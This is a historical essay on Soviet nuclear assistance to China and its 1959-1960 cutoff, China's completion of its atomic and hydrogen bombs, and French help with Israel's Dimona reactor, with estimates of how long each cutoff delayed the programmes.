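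Some shortcomings in Soviet aid had nothing to do with secrecy. The Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends* introduces transcripts of meetings in the autumn of 1957 at which Soviet and Chinese defence officials argued about poor blueprints, the training of technicians, weak points in Soviet technology, and money. An officer of the Chinese General Staff bluntly told the Soviets that the best solution would be to supply a finished missile that could carry an atomic bomb. Many Chinese officials in 1957 would have been happy to buy the finished product, despite China's frequent talk of self-reliance.

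Nie came to believe that the Soviets wanted China to copy their outdated equipment so that the Soviet Union could stay well ahead. The choice of the 1951 bomb and the R-2 supports his view. Even so, China had no bomb or missiles of its own and could learn a lot from old ones.

### The Taiwan Strait and the missing missile

In August 1958 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. The United States sent more forces to the area, and Khrushchev faced a possible nuclear war over an attack that Mao had not discussed with him. He may have had some warning. According to his son Sergei, when the two leaders met in Beijing a few weeks earlier, the Chinese had asked Khrushchev to promise military support in taking the islands, and he had avoided doing so.

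Khrushchev warned President Eisenhower on 7 September 1958 that the Soviet Union would treat an attack on China as an attack on itself. Despite this public support, he privately began to regret the 1957 agreement. He and Mao had already quarrelled that summer over Soviet proposals for a joint radio station and a joint submarine fleet. Timerbaev thinks the Soviet Union stopped the weapons aid because it feared that China would drag it into war with the West.

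The crisis also produced a smaller quarrel that seems to have angered Khrushchev at least as much. Taiwanese aircraft fired several Sidewinders, new American heat-seeking missiles, and one landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked to examine it. The Chinese did not reply at first, then said they were studying it themselves. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of material on the R-12, a Soviet missile with a much longer range than the R-2. When the Chinese handed over the Sidewinder several months later, they had reassembled it badly and its heat sensor was missing. The Soviets could not tell whether the Chinese had lost the sensor or kept it.

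After receiving Soviet technology for years, China was now withholding the one piece of American technology that Moscow wanted. Shen and Xia treat this as one reason Khrushchev broke his promise about the bomb model. After talking to the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, he decided that the offer of the model "must be reconsidered" and that, if relations did not improve, the later China mastered nuclear technology, the better.

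### The teaching model and the letter of June 1959

Before refusing to send the model, Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it. When the storeroom was ready, the officials said it was not secure enough, and the Chinese improved it until Soviet security specialists approved. In October 1958 the Chinese enquired about the model, and Moscow replied that it would come.

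The Soviet weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, had prepared the model by then or did so soon after. Staff loaded it into railway wagons with its manuals and test equipment. Guards watched the wagons for about half a year, but nobody gave an order to send them. In 1959 a deputy minister telephoned the Communist Party's Central Committee to ask for a decision.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the choice was very difficult because he knew breaking the agreement would offend the Chinese. But they were abusing the Soviet leadership and making territorial claims, and he did not want to behave like an obedient slave. According to the PIR Center article, the Central Committee ordered the model and the blueprints destroyed.

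In a letter dated 20 June 1959, which an embassy official handed to Zhou six days later, the Soviet leaders told the Chinese that they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain in Geneva. They said the West might wreck the talks if it learned that China was getting a sample bomb. They would decide what to do in about two years, once Western intentions were clearer. Meanwhile, Soviet experts would concentrate on helping China build its nuclear industry.

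They also argued that waiting would do no harm. Soviet specialists in China thought the country needed at least two more years to produce fissile material, and would need the full technical data for a bomb only then. This argument suited Moscow, but it was sound. If the specialists were right, China could go without the model for two years, until the middle of 1961, without delaying its bomb.

The letter was milder than its reputation suggests. The Wilson Center's introduction to the defence transcripts treats it as the formal end of the agreement, as Chinese accounts generally do, but Shen and Xia think Moscow at first meant it only as a warning. They point out that other military aid continued. In September 1959, for instance, Khrushchev approved sending six more specialists to Chinese defence institutes. But the promise to reconsider supplying the bomb was probably empty. Sergei Khrushchev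 recalled that his father had decided by May never to pass on nuclear secrets, and Moscow destroyed the model bomb, which it would hardly have done if it expected to deliver it in two years.

The Chinese leadership took the letter as a broken promise. In July Zhou told the officials running the programme that China would build the bomb itself and planned to take eight years. The project later got the code name 596, for June 1959.

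Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, called the refusal a "blunder" in his memoirs, arguing that it came too late to stop China's bomb and left Moscow without any leverage. He was right about the timing, since Negin's group had explained the design a year earlier and the Chinese were already building the plants. But he exaggerated the loss of leverage. Moscow still had hundreds of specialists in China and a great deal of equipment it had not yet delivered. It kept this leverage until the following summer, when it used it up.

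### The advisers go home

Khrushchev and Mao quarrelled again in October 1959, and Soviet help then slowed almost everywhere. In February 1960 the Chinese embassy in Moscow reported that the Soviets ignored, delayed or refused every request about nuclear weapons. In March the Soviet leadership approved stricter rules that barred its scientists abroad from showing foreigners any secret material the agreements did not cover.

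On 3 July 1960 Nie told Mao that Soviet assistance in defence science had already stopped and that some newly arrived experts acted only as "observers". He advised asking politely for what the agreements promised but not pressing, because pressing made China look desperate and encouraged Moscow to demand more control. Zhou largely agreed. In his view, if the Soviets wanted to withdraw specialists early, China should ask them once to stay and then express regret. It should buy essential technology from the West and acquire by other means whatever it could not buy.

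The nuclear specialists began leaving before the Soviet embassy announced the withdrawal of all Soviet experts on 18 July, blaming unfriendly treatment by the Chinese authorities. Those at the Institute of Atomic Energy received their orders in June. Eight at a nuclear design institute in Beijing followed on 6 July, and two days later five who had been installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant went home. The last nuclear specialist had gone by 23 August.

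This did much more damage than refusing the model. The five people from Lanzhou were working on producing fissile material, which the Soviets had identified a year earlier as the slowest part of the programme, and China had several other plants to finish.

When the Soviet specialists left in 1960, they took important blueprints and other materials with them. The loss mattered most at the plants that were still unfinished. Song Renqiong, the minister responsible for China's nuclear industry, recalled that some specialists left important documents for their Chinese colleagues, but Shen and Xia do not say how many did so or which documents they left. China also kept the reactor, the missiles and the Chinese engineers trained in both countries.

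The Soviets also went home knowing exactly where each of China's nuclear sites was, because they had helped to build them. According to the Nuclear Museum, this made the Chinese government fear an attack on the sites. The government ordered a new weapons design centre at a secret location, with many of its buildings underground.

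## How China finished its bomb, 1960–1967

Shen and Xia report that the Soviet Union had promised to help China build 30 nuclear plants and other facilities by 1959 or 1960. By their count, only nine were complete in September 1960, a few weeks after the last Soviet nuclear specialist went home. Nine had shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials, and 14 still had no complete mechanical design. Chinese engineers often had to start a project over because they had never mastered its main technology.

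These totals are a poor guide to how long the cutoff delayed the bomb, because China needed only some of the 30 projects to build it. A bomb required fissile material and a weapon design, and Soviet help with these had reached very different stages.

### What was missing in August 1960

Much of the detail comes from JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), a US government translation of chapters from China's official history of its nuclear industry. The history presents the work as a heroic struggle and often credits slogans with solving engineering problems. Its dates, counts of leaks and lists of missing parts are easier to trust.

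| Part of the project | What China had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | The main building and most of the large machines | Some important components, some technical data, and experience of running such a plant |
| Uranium gas for Lanzhou to enrich | Ore and chemists | The first supply, which Moscow had promised |
| Plutonium reactor | A foundation and 60–70 percent of the construction drawings | Nearly all the important equipment |
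| Reprocessing plant | Very little | A decision on which process to use |
| Weapon design | What Soviet lecturers had explained in 1958, and data for a research base | The model bomb and its blueprints |

In a 2009 study of the technology the Soviet Union transferred, Liu and Liu of China's National University of Defense Technology describe a plant that was to make reactor fuel. Chinese engineers had to solve its design, process and equipment problems by themselves. The lack of Soviet help there was a serious loss for the plutonium route but not for a uranium bomb.

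Lanzhou was well advanced partly because its managers had stopped trusting Moscow. After the Soviet letter of June 1959, they set out to get the main machines into the building by the end of the year, which the Soviet specialists on site thought was impossible. When the builders finished on 18 December, the specialists said the hall was too dirty and would take at least another month to clean. The managers sent in more than 1,400 people, who scrubbed it for 24 hours, and the first machines went in on 27 December. JPRS's translation calls this decisive. It may have gained only a few weeks, but Moscow could no longer withhold machines that were already in Lanzhou.

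The last specialists left the plant on 3 August 1960. They burned some of the technical data they did not take home. China was suffering a famine, and a few of the plant's workers talked of going home to farm.

### Finishing the enrichment plant

China had begun work on both uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb. After the Soviet withdrawal, the nuclear industry ministry concentrated on the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and paused construction of the plutonium reactor, though research for the reactor continued. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article arguing that China did not depend on Soviet aid, dates the choice of uranium to April 1960. If that is right, China had already chosen uranium because the reactor was behind, and the cutoff only confirmed the decision. Uranium was the quicker route for China because it already had most of an enrichment plant, whereas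 Britain had chosen plutonium because such a plant cost too much.

In January 1961 more than 20 teams began checking everything at Lanzhou, and they found 1,395 problems. They judged the Soviet design sound and the main machines complete, but some important components had never arrived. The government ordered factories across the country to make them. Workers at the plant replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed more than 10,000 leaks, because the uranium gas is corrosive and the whole system has to be airtight.

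Some of the necessary skill came from a laboratory that China had started building in Beijing in 1958, because the Soviet Union would not accept Chinese trainees at its own enrichment plants. Soviet experts taught there instead. By the time they left, 595 people at Lanzhou had a basic understanding of the enrichment process. Moscow could not close the laboratory, so it could go on testing procedures for the plant on a small set of machines.

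Losing the Soviet supply of uranium gas probably caused no delay, even though the Lanzhou plant could not run without it. In late 1960 two Chinese institutes built small makeshift facilities to produce the gas while work continued on a proper factory, an approach the Chinese called "riding a donkey in search of a horse." A trial in December 1960 produced the first gas of the right quality, about a year before Lanzhou was ready to test its first machines.

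The filters inside the machines were harder to replace. Chinese scientists took about two years to develop their own, and the factory making them did not produce a good batch until January 1967. Lanzhou therefore probably started up mainly with filters that came with the Soviet machines. The Soviet Union had already delivered enough filters for the first bomb, though it had withheld the knowledge of how to make them.

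Workers finished installing the machines in November 1962. By then the government aimed to test a bomb in 1964, and the start-up sequence in the Soviet design was too slow to meet that date. Chinese theorists worked out a new sequence that divided the machines into nine groups and drew off the first highly enriched uranium when only five groups were running, which saved half a year. At 11:05 a.m. on 14 January 1964, workers opened the valves and collected uranium fit for a weapon.

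### Designing a bomb without the model

The weapons institute in Beijing had opened in July 1958, mainly to receive the Soviet model bomb and learn from it. Its staff spent their first months putting up an office building and a storehouse for the model. They began serious research of their own only in early 1960, after Moscow had refused to send the model.

The senior scientists had learned their physics abroad, mostly long before the Soviet aid. Wang Ganchang, who led the experimental work, had earned his doctorate in Berlin in 1934 under Lise Meitner, a co-discoverer of nuclear fission, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). He had more recently worked at the Soviet-led institute at Dubna. Peng Huanwu, who guided the theory, had studied under the German physicist Max Born. Qian Sanqiang, the head of China's Institute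 of Atomic Energy, had trained in Paris with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. None of this had taught them to build a bomb, but they could work out from first principles much of what the Soviet blueprints would have shown them.

In the spring of 1960, the Chinese designers worked from some early Soviet design data for the weapons research base, along with foreign books and papers. They compared the two basic types of atomic bomb and chose the more difficult one, partly because it needed less uranium. That made sense because China's enrichment plant was not yet running.

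At first the theorists had no computer, so they worked with hand calculators in shifts around the clock. They took several months to calculate how the explosives would compress the uranium. A young physicist, Zhou Guangzhao, then confirmed their results with a separate theoretical argument. A computer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later produced the same result.

In a popular Chinese version of this episode, a Soviet expert had mentioned a figure aloud, the Chinese calculations kept contradicting it, and the team repeated them until Zhou proved the expert wrong. The story is plausible, since Soviet specialists had lectured on the bomb in 1958 and left little on paper. But the official account, in JPRS's translation, describes only the repeated calculations and Zhou's proof, and doesn't mention a Soviet figure.

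There is also a story that Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had worked at Los Alamos and Harwell, secretly helped China. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) states that Qian met him in East Germany in July 1959 and that they spent the summer going over detailed designs of the Nagasaki bomb. This is hard to reconcile with the following year's work, because a team that had those designs would hardly have needed months of hand calculation to understand how such a bomb behaves. If the two men did meet, Fuchs probably gave Qian general ideas rather than a design.

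In 1961 some officials questioned whether China could afford the programme during the famine. Mao insisted on continuing. The new research base in Qinghai stood more than 3,000 metres above sea level, and food was so short that 1,500 people there had to farm, herd, hunt and fish. Parts of the base were still unfinished at the end of 1962 because the Soviet designs for them had never arrived.

In September 1962 the ministry proposed to test a bomb within two years. The government approved, and Zhou Enlai took charge of a special commission of seven vice premiers and seven ministers that could order any part of the economy to help. The weapons institute completed its main theoretical design around the end of 1962. It carried out a scaled-down test without fissile material in November 1963 and a full-sized one in June 1964. Workers finished assembling the real bomb on 19 August 1964.

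The project's staff wore badges with its code name, 596. The bomb exploded on a tower at Lop Nor, in the Xinjiang desert, on 16 October 1964.

On 3 October, Khrushchev told Aiichiro Fujiyama, a visiting Japanese politician, that China would be able to set off a nuclear explosion. In the version Ichikawa quotes, he said Chinese scientists had learned what to do by watching how the Soviets worked and receiving equipment for making nuclear fuel. Khrushchev had an interest in claiming credit for the Chinese bomb, but he had also ordered the cutoff, and he no longer expected it to stop China. His colleagues removed him from office two days before the test, and Zhou Enlai called the test a farewell firework for him.

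### How long the cutoff delayed China

Several people had predicted when China would reach each stage. Their predictions give very different answers about the delay.

| Prediction | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of September 1958: plants finished | 1959 or 1960 | Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium in January 1964 |
| Soviet letter of June 1959: at least two years to fissile material | Mid-1961 or later | January 1964 |
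| Chinese plan of July 1959: bombs in stock within eight years | Mid-1967 | First test in October 1964 |
| Chinese plan of September 1962: a test within two years | Late 1964 | October 1964 |

China was more than three years late by the schedule in the 1958 agreement. But that schedule was already slipping while the Soviet specialists were still there, since the first large machines reached the hall at Lanzhou only four days before the end of 1959. The Soviet letter of June 1959 suggests a delay of up to two and a half years, but the two years it gave were a minimum and cannot be used as a forecast. China looks early against the eight-year plan, but Zhou set that plan after Moscow had refused to send the model bomb, and it covered building a stock of bombs, which takes longer than a single test.

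Lanzhou's timetable is a better basis for an estimate. Starting up the plant took 13 months under the new Chinese sequence and would have taken about 19 under the Soviet one. Suppose that with continued Soviet help the engineers had finished installing the equipment in 1961 instead of November 1962. Allowing 13 to 19 months for startup, the plant would have produced its first weapon-grade uranium between early 1962 and the middle of 1963. China took nine months to get from that uranium to a test. At the same pace, the test would have come between late 1962 and the spring of 1964, so the cutoff delayed it by between six months and two years. A little over a year is a reasonable middle figure.

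The installation date is the weakest part of this estimate. The Great Leap Forward (Mao's campaign to industrialise at speed) and the famine that followed would have slowed the work even with Soviet engineers on site. So would Mao's 1957 purge of supposed "rightists", which sent 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates to the countryside, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*. These troubles make a shorter delay more likely.

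The estimate also assumes that the bomb design would have been ready when the uranium was. With the Soviet model and its blueprints, it probably would have been. If Moscow had withheld only the model and kept helping at Lanzhou, China might have had uranium in 1962 before it had a design, because the designers did not finish their main theoretical work until about the end of that year. But the specialists' departure from Lanzhou delayed the uranium, which gave the designers time to catch up. By 1964 the uranium and the design were ready within months of each other, so most of the delay to the test probably came from the specialists' departure and very little from the refusal of the model.

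Shen and Xia are more cautious and give no number, but conclude that the cutoff hampered China's progress and may have postponed the test. Liu and Liu, as summarised in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, judge that after the Soviets left, China remained on course for a first test in 1964 or 1965. That describes how well China recovered, but China might still have tested earlier with Soviet help.

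### Did the aid help at all?

Russian experts have claimed that Soviet aid saved China 10 to 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* counters that China did not depend on the aid, which became a hindrance in the longer term. Its main example is the missing designs for the Beijing research reactor, but the reactor ran without them. The article also argues that China could not have depended on Soviet aid if it stayed on schedule after the aid ended. But by then, most of the Lanzhou enrichment plant was already built.

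China's plutonium programme gives some idea of how China would have fared with less Soviet help. China completed the reactor only in 1966 and had its first weapon-grade plutonium in September 1968, four years and eight months after the first uranium from Lanzhou. The gap arose partly because the government had paused the reactor to finish Lanzhou first, and partly because the Soviets had delivered much less for plutonium than for Lanzhou.

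China's later attempt to design its own enrichment machines also suggests how much time Soviet aid saved. Work on a larger type began in 1964, testing of single units started in 1970, and the final design was ready only in December 1979. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966, disrupted this work, which was also less urgent because Lanzhou was already running. Even so, China would have needed years to develop Lanzhou's machines by itself, and Soviet aid probably saved it about five years.

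Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, writes that the break with Moscow put China's weapons programme on a successful path, which would have been unlikely had it kept relying on Soviet help. He does not explain what would have gone wrong, but some evidence supports a milder version of his claim. The weapons institute spent about a year and a half preparing for a Soviet model that never arrived. As long as China expected to copy Soviet weapons, it had little reason to learn to design its own. Had the aid continued, China might have remained a generation behind, as Marshal Nie Rongzhen suspected Moscow wanted.

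The lost time hardly mattered for the first bomb, but unreliable aid hurt China more with the hydrogen bomb, where design was the main difficulty.

### The hydrogen bomb

China exploded a full-scale hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic test. The same step took the United States more than seven years and Britain about five. France tested its first atomic bomb four years before China but did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968. Even if the cutoff slowed China's first bomb, it clearly did not leave China permanently behind.

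The comparison makes China look somewhat faster than it was, because China began work on the hydrogen bomb long before its first atomic test. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reconstructs the history from Chinese memoirs and histories. The minister Liu Jie had asked the head of the Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one, and none of the answers satisfied him. He concluded that Moscow would never share the secret and that China would have to start early. In December 1960 a small group at Qian's institute began to study the theory while the weapons institute concentrated on the atomic bomb. The hydrogen bomb took six and a half years from that point.

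China did have one Soviet design to work from. In 1963 Peng's group began studying the "layer cake", a bomb the Soviet Union had tested ten years earlier, in which layers of fusion fuel surround an atomic bomb and make it more powerful. Zhang does not know how the group obtained the design. The 1957 agreement had promised China a sample of such a bomb, and in 1958 Soviet experts had helped design a Chinese plant for making fusion fuel. Peng had to fill in some missing data. After about a year the group decided that the design could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb.

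The theorists then searched for clues in the foreign press. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library. They found only a sentence about a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller, with no hint of what the idea was.

In February 1965 the ministry set 1968 as the target for a test. The theorists returned to the layer cake because they had nothing better, and that summer the ministry planned a very large version as an interim step. In September about 50 researchers went to Shanghai to use a computer. A programmer's typing error produced a spectacular result that was wrong but gave the group a useful clue. In the following weeks Yu Min, a theorist who had been in the small group since January 1961, worked out how an atomic bomb could set off a separate fusion stage. By early November the calculations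 supported his idea.

China tested a layer-cake bomb in May 1966, a small version of Yu's design on 28 December, and the full-scale version in June 1967. The ministry had planned the full-scale test for October 1967, but moved it up after hearing that France might test a hydrogen bomb first.

The theorists spent much of 1963 to 1965 on the layer cake, though it also helped them a little. The May 1966 test gave them measurements of how fusion fuel behaved, and the final bomb used leftover parts from a large layer-cake bomb they had been preparing as a backup. Zhang writes that China built its hydrogen bomb without foreign help. That seems right for Yu's idea, which the Soviets had not shared, but it is too strong for the whole project, since Soviet experts had helped design the fuel plant and the uranium came from Lanzhou. By 1965 the Chinese could design a more advanced weapon than any the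 Soviets had offered them, though they were still using the industry that the Soviets had helped build.

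## French aid to Israel and the completion of Dimona, 1956–1967

The break between France and Israel in 1960 was slower and much less complete than the Soviet withdrawal from China that year, when the specialists left within a few weeks. President Charles de Gaulle's government ordered an end to official French work on a plutonium plant near Dimona, in the Negev desert, but French companies stayed on for several years. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so the history rests on declassified American documents, historians' research and the memories of French officials, which disagree on several points.

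Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, interviewed two of the officials in June 1993. *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (1993) records the memories of a chemist who had learned to separate plutonium in Chicago and Montreal and who, by the late 1950s, handled foreign relations for the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993) is with a member of Goldschmidt's staff. Both men had forgotten a good deal, and Cohen suspected that Goldschmidt's lapses of memory were deliberate, according to doc.surf.

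### What France agreed to build

In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, to find out how Israel could build the industry for a nuclear explosive. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) says Peres wanted to buy as complete a package as possible from abroad. Ernst Bergmann, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, preferred self-reliance. Bergmann asked the United States for a reactor in July 1956, but Israel dropped the idea after the Americans answered that the reactor could make plutonium and would need strict inspection.

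Israel had already sold nuclear know-how to France. Around 1953 Bergmann offered the CEA a method of extracting uranium from poor ore for 100 million old francs. Goldschmidt recalled that they settled on about 60 million and that five or six books of instructions arrived the next day. The Americans published the same method in 1955, so it stayed secret for only about two years after the sale.

Peres and Bergmann met the leaders of the CEA in Paris in September 1956. Goldschmidt remembered them asking for help to develop something like a "nuclear capacity". They added that once Washington saw Israel becoming independent in nuclear energy, it would probably give the guarantee of Israel's existence that it had always refused. By Cohen and Burr's account, the two sides agreed in principle on a small research reactor, with no reprocessing plant. Goldschmidt thought the reactor had been larger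 from the start, though he admitted he could not remember when the size was settled.

By the autumn of 1957 the plan was far more ambitious.

| Item | Supplier | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | The CEA and French industry | Officially 24 megawatts, with room to increase the power |
| Uranium | France | Part on loan, part for sale over a long period |
| Reprocessing plant | The company Saint-Gobain | A separate contract |
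| Know-how | The CEA | A large cash payment |
| Heavy water | Norway, from British surplus | A promise of peaceful use, with inspection rights |

The last item came under a February 1959 agreement. Finkelstein confirmed that the Israelis had wanted a reactor they could run at higher power, and that they later raised its power to 40 megawatts. In August 1957, the head of Norway's atomic institute was already describing it as a 40-megawatt "production reactor".

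Saint-Gobain, which built the separation plant at Marcoule, was still finishing it for France while selling Israel a second version. The French state had to approve the sale, although the contract for the underground plant was between Israel and the company, outside the official deal, as Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) describes it. Francis Perrin, the CEA's scientific head, was glad to help with a reactor but hesitated for days or weeks over the plutonium plant. Pierre Guillaumat, the CEA's administrative head, finally insisted on a yes or a no. Goldschmidt caught Perrin in the courtyard as he was getting into his car, and Perrin signed, though he complained afterwards that Goldschmidt had extorted the signature.

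The political signatures were just as hurried. Ginsburg's *A back-dated deal with a toppled French PM* retells the story from a biography of Peres. On 30 September 1957 the foreign minister, Christian Pineau, told Peres that the Americans might punish France and that the Soviet Union might arm Egypt with nuclear weapons. Peres promised that the reactor was for peaceful purposes and that Israel would consult France before using it for anything else. Pineau signed. Prime Minister Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury lost a vote of confidence that night and signed the next morning, on a paper dated the previous day.

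The sources are not fully consistent. Goldschmidt remembered Pineau as entirely in favour of the deal. Cohen and Burr date the signing to 3 October in one place and 30 October in another. According to Cohen's notes on the Goldschmidt interview, the next prime minister, Félix Gaillard, learned of the Israeli agreement only months later. In the transcript, however, Goldschmidt says this about a different secret agreement, between France, Italy and West Germany.

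### Why French governments agreed

Finkelstein gave sympathy as the main reason France helped Israel. Many French politicians thought Israel was in danger and wanted it to survive. France was also fighting Algerian nationalists, and feeling against the Arab world was strong in Paris. The two countries then fought as allies in the Suez crisis. American and Soviet pressure forced Israel to withdraw from the Egyptian territory it had taken, and French Prime Minister Guy Mollet felt that he owed Israel something. Goldschmidt had heard that Mollet, near the end of his life, counted saving Israel among his greatest achievements.

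The French also wanted to sell Israel a reactor. Canada had just announced, with great publicity, that it would give one to India, and Goldschmidt explained that an atomic energy commission earned respect by supplying a reactor abroad. Guillaumat regretted only that France could not boast about the sale, because the engineering firm that was to build the reactor feared an Arab boycott. Mollet wanted a very high price, and as part of the payment Israel had to buy two dilapidated French ships.

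A general on the CEA's governing committee also argued that the agreement would give France secrets that, he claimed, Jewish physicists in America were passing to Israel. Finkelstein called this stupid, and neither he nor Goldschmidt believed that Israel had given France any important nuclear knowledge in return.

François de Rose, who handled atomic affairs at the foreign ministry, thought the plan was madness because of how the Americans would react, but his ministers overruled him.

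Producing fissile material had been the slowest part of the British and French bomb projects, and France was selling Israel the means to do it. Goldschmidt argued that France had not been helping Israel to make a bomb because the French did not know how to make one themselves in 1956, but this is a weak defence given what France was selling. Perrin confirmed in 1986 that the Dimona complex had been a weapons project from the start.

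### De Gaulle's order and the 1960 compromise

De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and soon stopped the project with Italy and West Germany, but the one with Israel continued for another two years. Goldschmidt guessed that Jacques Soustelle, de Gaulle's first minister in charge of atomic energy, was so friendly to Israel that he kept the matter to himself. Soustelle left that post in 1960, which fits Goldschmidt's guess. After that, the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told de Gaulle that he had to stop the plutonium plant.

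Finkelstein thought de Gaulle had little against Israel but wanted peace in Algeria and needed to offer the Arab governments something. Historians add that de Gaulle believed a great power should not share nuclear weapons with anyone. That was certainly his general view, but France still sought American nuclear help in the same years.

In the usual historical account, Couve demanded in May 1960 that Israel announce the reactor and open it to international inspection, and threatened to withhold uranium if it refused. Ben-Gurion went to Paris in June. (His 1967 *Letter to French General Charles de Gaulle* dates their second meeting to 17 June.) Israel offered assurances that it would not make weapons, and Peres spent the following months bargaining with Couve. France dropped its demand for inspection, and Israel agreed to announce the reactor and finish it without official French help, while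 French companies completed their existing contracts.

The two Frenchmen Cohen interviewed did not describe this bargaining, and their memories of what stopped differ.

| Account | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt, to Cohen | Work on the plutonium plant and, he believed, all deliveries of equipment | Completion of the reactor |
| Cohen's own version, put to both men | Help from one government to the other | Saint-Gobain's contracts |
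| Finkelstein, to Cohen | The employment of the French project company's staff | The same people's work, for a new employer |
| Jewish Virtual Library | The French government's involvement | Saint-Gobain's work on the reprocessing plant |

The man who ran the project company told Finkelstein that it dismissed all its staff on orders from Paris, and that the Israelis set up another company the same day and hired them all back. Finkelstein placed this soon after de Gaulle's return to power, which could mean 1958 rather than 1960. If so, de Gaulle's officials had already tried and failed to stop the work once before 1960.

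Goldschmidt is probably wrong about the equipment, or right only about official deliveries. He had left the details to a deputy, partly because he was Jewish and did not want to be accused of favouring Israel. When Cohen pressed him, he said he didn't know how the Israelis had continued. Saint-Gobain could hardly have finished a chemical plant without equipment, unless nearly all of it had arrived by the summer of 1960. Finkelstein thought de Gaulle probably knew the project was continuing. An official break would have suited both governments if everyone involved expected the companies to work around it.

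### What the Americans heard in December 1960

American officials worked out what the project was in the second half of 1960. An Israeli official had told their ambassador during a helicopter flight that the building site was a textile plant. In November a member of the CEA told the American atomic energy representative in Paris that the CEA was not helping Israel build a power reactor. This was literally true, because the Dimona reactor was not meant to produce electricity.

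On 16 December, Couve admitted to Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, that France had helped to build a copy of the Marcoule plant. He said France would supply the raw materials and take back any plutonium. Couve was imprecise about the type of reactor, since those at Marcoule used graphite and Israel's heavy water, but about right on the size. He seems to have described the original agreement as if it were still in force, six months after the order to stop the plutonium plant. By January the French were also promising to send French inspectors.

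Ben-Gurion had announced the reactor to parliament in December and called it entirely peaceful. In January he told the American ambassador that returning the plutonium was a French condition "as far as we know". Neither government mentioned the reprocessing plant in the answers that the State Department passed to Congress. The omission mattered because a state with its own reprocessing plant could keep the plutonium even if it had promised to send used fuel to France.

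John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told President Eisenhower on 19 December that his staff believed there was such a plant. An intelligence committee reached the same conclusion that month (Burr and Cohen, 2024, *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*). Later American assessments left the question open or accepted Israel's denials. American teams visited Dimona repeatedly from 1961 to 1969 but never found the underground plant.

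The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* argues that American pressure on France and Israel might have ended the project if Washington had discovered it soon after construction began in early 1958. This is plausible because Israel then had little more than an excavated site and a set of contracts, and France could have cancelled before delivering much. By December 1960, the reactor's dome was already standing.

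### Uranium, plutonium and the first weapons

In December 1963, Israel told the United States that the French group would hand over the reactor by mid-January 1964. American visitors that month found most of the site complete or nearly so. The reprocessing plant was the last part of the complex to be finished. French sources date its completion to around 1965, "with some delays", and Israel reportedly began producing plutonium in 1966. Even Goldschmidt, who visited Dimona in 1963, did not see the underground plant.

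France and Israel also quarrelled over uranium. According to Ynetnews' *Argentina sold uranium powder to Israel*, France severely restricted the supply in 1963, and Israel then tried to extract its own from phosphates, found this too expensive and looked abroad. Burr and Cohen (2013), in *Israel's Quest for Yellowcake*, found that Israel secretly acquired 80 to 100 tons of uranium oxide from Argentina in 1963–64. Goldschmidt remembered the events in the opposite order, with the French discovering around 1964 that Israel was buying uranium behind their backs and cutting off their own supply in anger. The US Embassy in Argentina (1964) reported in September 1964 that the Argentine sale had begun in January 1963. Israel was therefore buying early enough for its purchases to have angered the French as Goldschmidt remembered, though the restrictions may have started before he noticed them.

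France also kept about 20 tons of Israeli uranium, and Goldschmidt conceded that the French "didn't behave very well". Keeping the uranium was the closest France came to recalling anything, and it was possible only because the uranium was already in France.

The evidence for a weapon comes mainly from Israelis who spoke many years later. The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'* reports that Elie Geisler, a former atomic official, said he guarded a plutonium core during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Yitzhak Yaakov, who oversaw weapons development for the Israeli army, said that officials had considered exploding a device in the Sinai desert to frighten Egypt. The Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo* plays down the Sinai idea, saying it lasted 24 hours and never became feasible. The two men's accounts agree that Israel had at least one crude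 device, or the parts for one, by June 1967. Burr and Cohen are less exact but compatible with these accounts, placing Israel at the threshold of a weapons capability in the late 1960s.

### How much time Israel lost

The reactor was finished roughly when people in 1960 expected. Israel's ambassador told Herter that December that the reactor needed another three or four years, and it was ready in about three. That summer, an Israeli oil executive had expected it to be finished in about two years. But both forecasts came after de Gaulle's order, so they may already have allowed for some lost help. A delay of up to a year would be hard to detect.

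The reprocessing plant was the final bottleneck, although Israel did not need it until the reactor had produced used fuel. In 1964 American agencies calculated that the reactor, if run for plutonium from January 1964 to January 1966, could make enough for up to two test devices. Israel would therefore have needed to run it for one to two years to make enough for a first bomb. With a reprocessing plant ready on time, Israel could have had the material between early 1965 and early 1966. It began to produce plutonium during 1966, so the late plant delayed it by between a few months and a year and a half.

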